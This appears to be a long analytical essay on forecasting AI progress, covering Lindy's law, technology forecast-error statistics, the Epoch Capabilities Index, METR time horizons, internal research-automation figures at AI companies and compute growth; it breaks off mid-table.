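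If a trend is a complete mystery, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. He illustrates it with a sign beside a geyser. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, the next is unlikely to come within the hour, but if it was ten minutes ago, another may well come soon. In its usual form, the rule says that a trend that has lasted t years will end within the next s years with probability

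s / (t + s).

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/9, or about 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least seven more is 50%.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. If the trend is the rise of reasoning models, which started with o1-preview in September 2024, it was 20 months old when Alexander's reply appeared in May 2026. The chance that it ends within two years would then be 24/44, or 55%. Lindy's law also assumes that the observer is seeing the trend at a random point in its life, and Alexander says he doesn't know what the underlying probability distribution would mean for AI. The 22% is best read as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how AI improves.

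### What past technologies suggest about forecast errors

Systematic data are a better guide than a few chosen cases to how far technology trends can be trusted. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and household appliances, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they made forecasts from many past dates, estimating the trend from the five most recent yearly changes, and compared them with actual later costs. They made 6,391 forecasts in total, looking up to 20 years ahead.

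They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount plus a random surprise, and later years start from wherever the surprise left the cost. METR's straight-line fit instead treats each departure from the line as temporary. In a random walk, surprises accumulate, and the uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast:

expected squared error = v² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

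Here v is the typical size of a yearly surprise in the logarithm, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from future surprises, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the average rate from limited data. With five yearly changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times v after one year, 4.5 times after five and 7.7 times after ten.

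The formula predicted the actual forecast errors well once Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each year's unexpected change in cost to carry over into the next. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. Their main example is solar modules, whose price per watt fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. From 1980, the price fell by an average of about 10% a year. Based on the errors across all the technologies, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

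These results apply to technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Expert opinion was no better a guide to nuclear costs. For several decades, forecasts for the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

Wright's law forecasts a technology's cost from a measure of effort, the total amount produced so far, instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that these forecasts usually erred in the same direction as those based on time, and by a similar amount. Plotting AI ability against compute instead of dates may therefore leave much of the uncertainty in place.

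Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. In their data, v is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in natural logarithms. METR's long-run trend of 3.4-fold growth a year corresponds to a rate of 1.22, which would make v about 0.95. With six years of data, the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of four after one year and seven after two, in either direction. This applies their relation outside the data behind it, which cover costs rather than abilities and in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of only 0.84. Still, the long-run trend missed by about a factor of three over the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which is an ordinary error by this standard.

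## How much each generation of models improved on the last

Extrapolating from one model generation to the next requires a scale that can measure both. METR's time horizons provide one for software and research tasks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of skills. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 16 points higher than GPT-5. The later jump was smaller, but it took 13 months instead of 29, so the yearly gain rose from about 10 points to about 15.

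### How the index puts benchmarks on one scale

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that every score follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores.

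Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Older models can be compared on an easy benchmark and newer ones on a hard benchmark, and the scores of models that took both show how much harder the second is. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption about progress.

The scores determine only relative positions, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' original scale equals about 24 ECI points. The index has no true zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more able than one at 130.

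Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain on its index to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Whether it is depends on the logistic formula, since a differently shaped curve could fit the same scores while stretching some parts of the scale and shrinking others. The index also reduces each model to one number, which hides uneven performance across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. GPT-6 Astra is similarly uneven. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

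### Why single benchmarks saturate

A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it flattens at both ends even if ability rises steadily. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 ECI points and a slope of 0.2 per point, models at 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Each model is 10 ECI points better than the one before, but the gains in score are 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points. Someone who saw only this benchmark would conclude that progress had sped up and then nearly stopped.

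Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and neither of two recent ones lasted much more than a year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a model has to explore, work out the rules, choose a goal and plan how to reach it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People can solve all the environments. The best model scored 0.5% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September.

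The gains from 0.5% to 30% and from 30% to 63% are nearly equal in percentage points. The logistic formula instead measures ability by the logarithm of the odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), and by that measure the first gain is 4.4 and the second only 1.4. The first took about four months and the second six weeks, so the rate was roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but they show how a steady rate in log-odds can look like a sudden breakthrough in percentage scores.

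The result also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. Astra scored 63% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that managed the model's memory using OpenAI's own methods. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. On the log-odds scale, changing the harness added 6.4, more than all the progress from 0.5% to 63%. A fair comparison between generations has to use the same harness for both, so ARC Prize treats 63% as the comparable figure.

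FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, went from a best score of about 5% in July 2025 to saturation in September 2026. Some of that rise comes from corrections to the benchmark rather than better models, because a correct answer earns no credit if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI made the corrections in June 2026, leaving 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. Models all scored higher on the corrected version but ranked in a similar order, according to Digital Applied (2026).

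The newest models were all tested on the corrected version. OpenAI's figures, which Vellum reproduces, are 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These models have ECI scores of about 162, 164 and 166. Astra therefore scored 24 percentage points higher than Opus 5 on the benchmark with an ECI score about four points higher, because the models were in a range where benchmark scores rise steeply with capability and Astra is especially strong at mathematics. A successor that improved on Astra by about another four ECI points could gain at most 2.4 percentage points on the benchmark.

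### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

The table compares OpenAI's models on the ECI. The scores come from Epoch AI, except for those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which come from Jaeho Lee. Another Epoch AI page gives Astra a score of 167.

| Older model | Newer model | Months between | Gain in ECI points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 29 | 23.8 | 10 |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-6 Astra (166) | 13 | 16 | 15 |
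| GPT-4 (126.2) | GPT-4.5 (137.6) | 23 | 11.4 | 6 |
| GPT-4.5 (137.6) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 5 | 12.4 | 28 |
| o3 (147.1) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 4 | 2.9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (162) | GPT-6 Astra (166) | 2 | 4 | 26 |

Measurement error probably doesn't explain the increase from 10 to 15 points a year. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, which puts the yearly gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 between 8 and 12 points. If Astra's score is uncertain by three points either way, like the scores of other recent models, the later rate is between 12 and 18. The rates in the last rows are much less reliable because they cover only a few months, so an error of two or three points changes them a lot.

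The size of a jump also depends on which older model is the baseline. GPT-5 was 24 points better than GPT-4 but only three points better than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. GPT-6 Astra was 16 points better than GPT-5 and about four points better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers now release improvements more often, so users see smaller, more frequent steps. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models in turn set a new high, and none kept it for more than about three and a half months.

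A forecaster should therefore extrapolate the yearly rate and multiply it by the expected time between releases. At 14 points a year, the gain would be 15 points for a generation released after 13 months and 34 points for one released after 29. A forecaster who assumed the next jump would equal the last would predict the same gain in both cases.

Other indexes can show a different improvement for the same release. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, at first gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 61 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Within a week, Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised its index and scored Astra at 53, six points ahead of Sol, though neither model had changed.

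OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It scored 62 on a still newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 57 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. A scale that records only the best score would not show the fall in cost.

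### Version numbers and compute

The number in a model's name is a poor guide to how much compute was used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, increases of about 160-fold and 70-fold. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that each half-step in the version number had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 broke this pattern, probably using less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster by expanding its reinforcement learning.

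Ho and colleagues also found that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, a model with similar scores that xAI had released a month earlier. They warn against treating this as one month of algorithmic progress, since a fivefold saving every month would compound to a more than 200-million-fold saving in a year. Two companies can use very different amounts of compute at the same time, so the gap between their models doesn't only reflect progress.

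To separate compute from better methods, Ho and colleagues used the relation

C = k · ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods, and found an average of 0.168. Ten times the compute then adds 0.39 units of ability, or about 9 ECI points. The separate families give between 7 and 11. These are logarithmic returns, and a 70-fold increase, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would add about 17 points.

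Better algorithms added another 0.3 units a year, or about 7 points, by the same method. Each year, developers needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach a given ability, although estimates for the three families range from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. Compute that grows fourfold a year adds 0.23 units. The two contributions total about 0.53 units a year, close to the 0.55 by which the best models improved.

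These estimates make GPT-4.5's result look ordinary. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, they predict a gain of about 9 points from the extra compute alone, and the actual gain was 11. Meta's models were much smaller than GPT-4.5, so the prediction is rough.

### The plateau reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, then known as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at programming. Bloomberg reported that new models from Google and Anthropic were also falling short of their developers' hopes. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI progress as a whole was plateauing.

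OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It had an ECI score of 137.6, the highest of any model without reasoning training but five points below o1, released two months earlier. The reports had correctly described a slowdown in one method. According to Epoch AI, models without reasoning training improved by only about 6 points a year. The wider conclusion that AI progress as a whole was slowing was wrong, because reasoning training was already producing faster gains. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, two months before the reports appeared.

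The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the argument. Users who had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4 were disappointed, and many complained so strongly about losing GPT-4o, the model it replaced, that OpenAI restored access within days. In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI would get much better. He argued that larger pretraining runs had stopped bringing broad improvement and that companies had turned to refining models after pretraining, which helped with particular tasks but did not replace those broad gains. He thought steady, gradual progress was more likely than a transformation of the economy.

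The two baselines in the table explain part of the disappointment. People who had already used o3 saw an improvement of about three points, while those who moved from GPT-4 saw one of 24. The improvement over o3 was still consistent with the trend of 14 points a year, because three points in four months is about 10 a year, and 14 is well within the margin of error.

The best ECI score kept rising, from 150 for GPT-5 to 153 in November 2025, 155 in December and 162 in June 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is a gain of 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, as large as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took twice as long. This is strong evidence against a plateau in benchmark performance after GPT-5, but weaker evidence against Newport's doubts about AI's value at work, because developers can train models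 to do well on benchmarks.

Both episodes show how a single release can mislead. Observers compared GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with the leap to GPT-4, which had come after a longer wait and from a much larger increase in compute. They also inferred the future of all AI methods from the results of one method.

### The faster rise since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the ECI grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also reports that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster after October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and with heavier spending on reinforcement learning.

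Ho and colleagues had found almost the same break with an earlier version of the data. They fitted two straight lines that meet at whatever date fits best, and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, or from about 8 ECI points a year to 16. When they tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, they still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases, so the break is not conclusive on its own. The contrast is also sharper because the best score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and April 2024. METR's separate evidence makes a real acceleration more likely, though many of the same models appear in both records.

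Growth has been steady since then. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI fits a straight line rising 14 points a year to all the record-setting reasoning models of this period. The acceleration therefore looks like a change from one constant rate to a higher one, with no further speed-up by mid-2026.

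Claude Fable 5.2 may be the first sign of faster progress. If scores had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5's, they would have reached about 168 in November 2026, six points below Claude Fable 5.2's score. Bogaart and colleagues also place it above the trend that held before Astra. But it is a single model, and Epoch AI's scores shift slightly whenever new results are added. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's switch to a new statistical method, which can also alter how old and new scores compare.

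Ho and colleagues tested how well a straight line would have predicted progress once reasoning models appeared. They fitted the line to data up to September 2024, just before those models came out, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose the hardest date to forecast from, so the result is reassuring for short forecasts. But the test covers only one change of method, and that change sped up progress.

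### Converting index points into task length

As Lewis argued, steady gains on the ECI correspond to exponential growth in METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues matched their ability estimates with the horizons in Kwa and colleagues' data, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models, and used the rest to check it. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

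Each added unit of ability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, so the yearly factor is

e^(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6.

This is a doubling about every four months. Ho and colleagues give about five months in their main text, but their calculation in a footnote gives four. Their 95% interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to 5-fold to 12-fold growth. By Epoch AI's simpler rule, five points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched.

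The next table applies the formula to five models and compares the results with METR's estimates on its original tasks.

| Model | Ability (C) | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

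The formula gets the scale of growth right, but its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is off by a factor of two, or about four months of progress. It underestimates both Claude models, probably because METR's tasks are mostly software and Claude models are better at programming than their overall ability suggests.

The match may also be weaker than it looks. The ability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but both rise over time, and any two quantities that rise together will be strongly correlated. A better test would be to use the index to predict which of two models released at the same time has the longer horizon. Judging by the two Claude models, the index would often fail this test.

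An error of only 0.1 units in ability, or a little over two ECI points, changes the horizon in hours by about 45%. Ho and colleagues forecast an ability of about 4.4 units for October 2028, which they convert to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 24-hour days but 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

The conversion has roughly held since then. By Epoch AI's rule, GPT-6 Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 equals 3.2 doublings. Applying those doublings to GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's newer suite gives about 33 hours, close to the working week in the second-hand report on Astra.

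## What AI achieves on real research work

The best models can reportedly finish well-defined tasks that take a person a working week, but they do much worse on the everyday work of the companies that build them. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff use AI in their research. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI's figure measures how much AI can do without help and METR's is an estimate of how fast models are improving.

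### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A success here means that the agent finished without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The human working times are estimates. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If OpenAI counted some of that work as successful, the true success rates are lower.

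Success depends heavily on the kind of work. In the next table, the rates for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the report. The other figures are OpenAI's.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
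| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

This unevenness makes the rise since March hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring and writing software to run models, an increase in monitoring's share of tasks from 20% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47%, even if the agents had not improved at anything. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would lower the success rate. A fixed set of tasks would avoid the problem, but it would no longer represent the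 work that researchers currently do.

Researchers' use of agents grew much faster than the success rates. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily computation was worth more than $600 in mid-August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. TechRadar puts it at $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October. The heaviest tenth of users reached about $23,000 a day. These sums measure the computation used in research, so they can't show how much faster the research is going.

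In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But they still credited people with most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers attributed every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring named no central idea that came from a model.

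### How far real work lags behind benchmarks

Naam measures the gap between benchmarks and real work by converting ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and comparing them with the horizons on research work inside OpenAI and Google. Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For matching models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

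He also estimates that the best model available on 1 September would have a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are a fairer comparison because they use the same models on both sides. The benchmark horizons in both comparisons are converted from an index, not measured directly by METR.

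OpenAI's published success rates give a similar internal horizon. Each month's two success rates determine the 50% horizon and the steepness β of METR's curve. The table uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges, as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness β | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
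| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of one working week is about 18 times the October figure, but the 80% horizon barely grew. This agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

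The 80% horizon is much less certain than the 50% one because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimate would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and the result would change from almost no growth to a doubling. A slightly different mix of tasks could easily cause that difference. It is therefore much clearer that a large gap exists between the two horizons than that the gap has grown. More data on tasks shorter than two hours would make the 80% estimate more reliable.

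Naam discusses three criticisms of his comparison. One is that the ECI may not be the right index. The conversion from index to horizon is imprecise, but by Ho and colleagues' formula, the index would have to be off by about 23 points to produce a 33-fold gap, which is almost the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Converting to an 80% horizon adds uncertainty, since METR's own 80% figures have changed by a factor of about two depending on the fitting method. The two errors together are still unlikely to explain the whole gap.

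Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has published less about its internal work, which he criticises, and he calls on AI companies to compete on transparency. Anthropic's lead on public benchmarks is too small to close the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scores eight ECI points more than GPT-6 Astra, which by Epoch AI's rule corresponds to about three times the horizon. Anthropic could still be better than its competitors at using agents in everyday research, which public benchmarks would not show.

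The third criticism is that some real tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for a result that the available data can't provide, or leave out information that an agent has no way to find. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon above zero on the whole set. Benchmark designers remove such tasks when they find them. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks in each length range were impossible and the agents failed all of them, the same calculation on the remaining tasks would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for October. That is nearly three times the original estimate but still far below the benchmark horizons.

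Naam's evidence is therefore strong on how well AI currently works unaided, but if the gap stayed constant, the forecast progress would only arrive later. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. His stronger claim, that AI's ability in real work is growing much more slowly than forecasters expect, requires the gap to keep widening.

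### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied the rate of progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data. The team had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

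The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

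METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic is now progressing about 2 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and also draws on the interviews and other internal evidence. If AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up, and the causes simply add up, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

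The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 for different methods, and one of 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

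According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it is. If the earlier rate was 20% below normal, a measured 1.9-fold speed-up would be about 1.5-fold relative to a normal period. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on less clear-cut work may have been slower. METR adds that its estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

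Outsiders can't check much of METR's analysis because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He says that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors and could show other developers how to go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

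METR had some independence from the company. KSL reports that METR takes donations but no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. The conclusion is therefore less likely to reflect what the team already believed, but this doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

Even with full access, Anthropic is uncertain how much AI speeds up its research. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up the work, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less definite private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. From the numbers in the private version, METR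 calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little thought, and a person finishing some tasks 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company by that much.

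### Whether the findings conflict

An agent can speed up research considerably even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose that an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, and that a researcher checks every result and does each failed task again from the start. If checking takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends an average of

20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes

per task instead of 180, and works about 1.5 times as fast. But if checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to 187 minutes and the agent slows the researcher down. The benefit therefore depends as much on how easily people can check the work as on the agent's success rate.

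Both companies' experience fits this account. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. OpenAI's researchers also value their agents highly but credit people with most of the central ideas. A low rate of unaided success is therefore no reason to reject METR's estimate, and a doubling in the rate of progress does not show that agents can replace researchers.

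The other companies report little sign of a comparable acceleration, so there is still disagreement about how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's internal index, which combines public and private benchmarks, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Even if the two scales were directly comparable, that would be only about 17% faster than the ECI's 14 points a year. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although some of the work is becoming automated.

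Anthropic may have accelerated earlier than its competitors, or the change may look larger than it was because the comparison starts from a slow period. METR's estimate is lower when it includes other companies' models, which is compatible with either explanation. The companies also use different indexes and periods. The evidence that progress has become about twice as fast therefore covers one company and well-specified tasks, which is too narrow to establish a new rate for the whole industry.

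Naam's data also raise the possibility that progress differs between kinds of ability. Agents became much better at completing longer tasks about half the time but hardly better at completing short ones reliably, according to the rough estimate from OpenAI's success rates. If that pattern is real, a company can gain a great deal from agents whose work people check, while agents improve slowly at work that needs high reliability without supervision. OpenAI's figures can't rule out that the pattern comes from a change in what researchers delegate.

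### Output outside the laboratories

More activity doesn't necessarily lead to more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. This gap matters for claims that AI speeds up research, because companies can count lines of code and experiments more easily than they can measure useful discoveries. OpenAI cautioned in September that growth in lines of code does not correspond neatly to research progress.

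Other parts of the work limit what faster coding can achieve. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed what a rise in code output implies about research speed. Suppose every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding takes half the time. Even if coding became instantaneous, people would still have to do the other half, so they could finish at most twice as many projects and produce at most twice as much code. If code output more than doubles, people are probably writing more code per project.

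A reader of Kwa's analysis described such a case. Because building products had become easier, teams could test ideas they would otherwise have dropped, but they found good ideas about as often as before. The extra code was not necessarily wasted, but the number of successful products grew much less than the amount of code. The same could happen in AI research if deciding what to try remains the slow step. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions. The fixed proportions are also a simplification, because code that is easy to produce can sometimes replace other work, for example when researchers run a quick test instead of debating a design.

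Comparing people working with and without AI in experiments should avoid these problems, but these experiments are becoming harder to run. METR's first trial with software developers found that AI slowed them down by 20%, and in August 2025 it began a larger trial with newer tools. In an update the following February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse probably include the developers who gain most from AI, so the trial likely underestimates the speed-up. METR considers its result an unreliable measure of how current tools affect productivity.

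## Whether compute, data and research effort can keep growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mainly because developers spend more on each training run. That spending can't keep growing this fast for many more years, and the supply of human-written text is also limited. Better algorithms have added about as much to progress as extra compute has, and they face no obvious physical limit. AI systems now do part of the research behind those algorithms, so long-range forecasts depend heavily on whether AI-driven research can keep speeding itself up.

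### Where the growth in compute comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that each year training compute grows 5-fold, the cost of training 3.5-fold, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips 1.49-fold. Higher spending and better chip performance per dollar together account for the growth in compute, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. The pattern predates language models. Epoch AI finds that training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending.

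The table shows what would happen if spending grew more slowly. The middle row uses 70% a year, the rate at which the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Time for a tenfold increase | ECI points per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5.2-fold | 17 months | 13 | 4.5 months |
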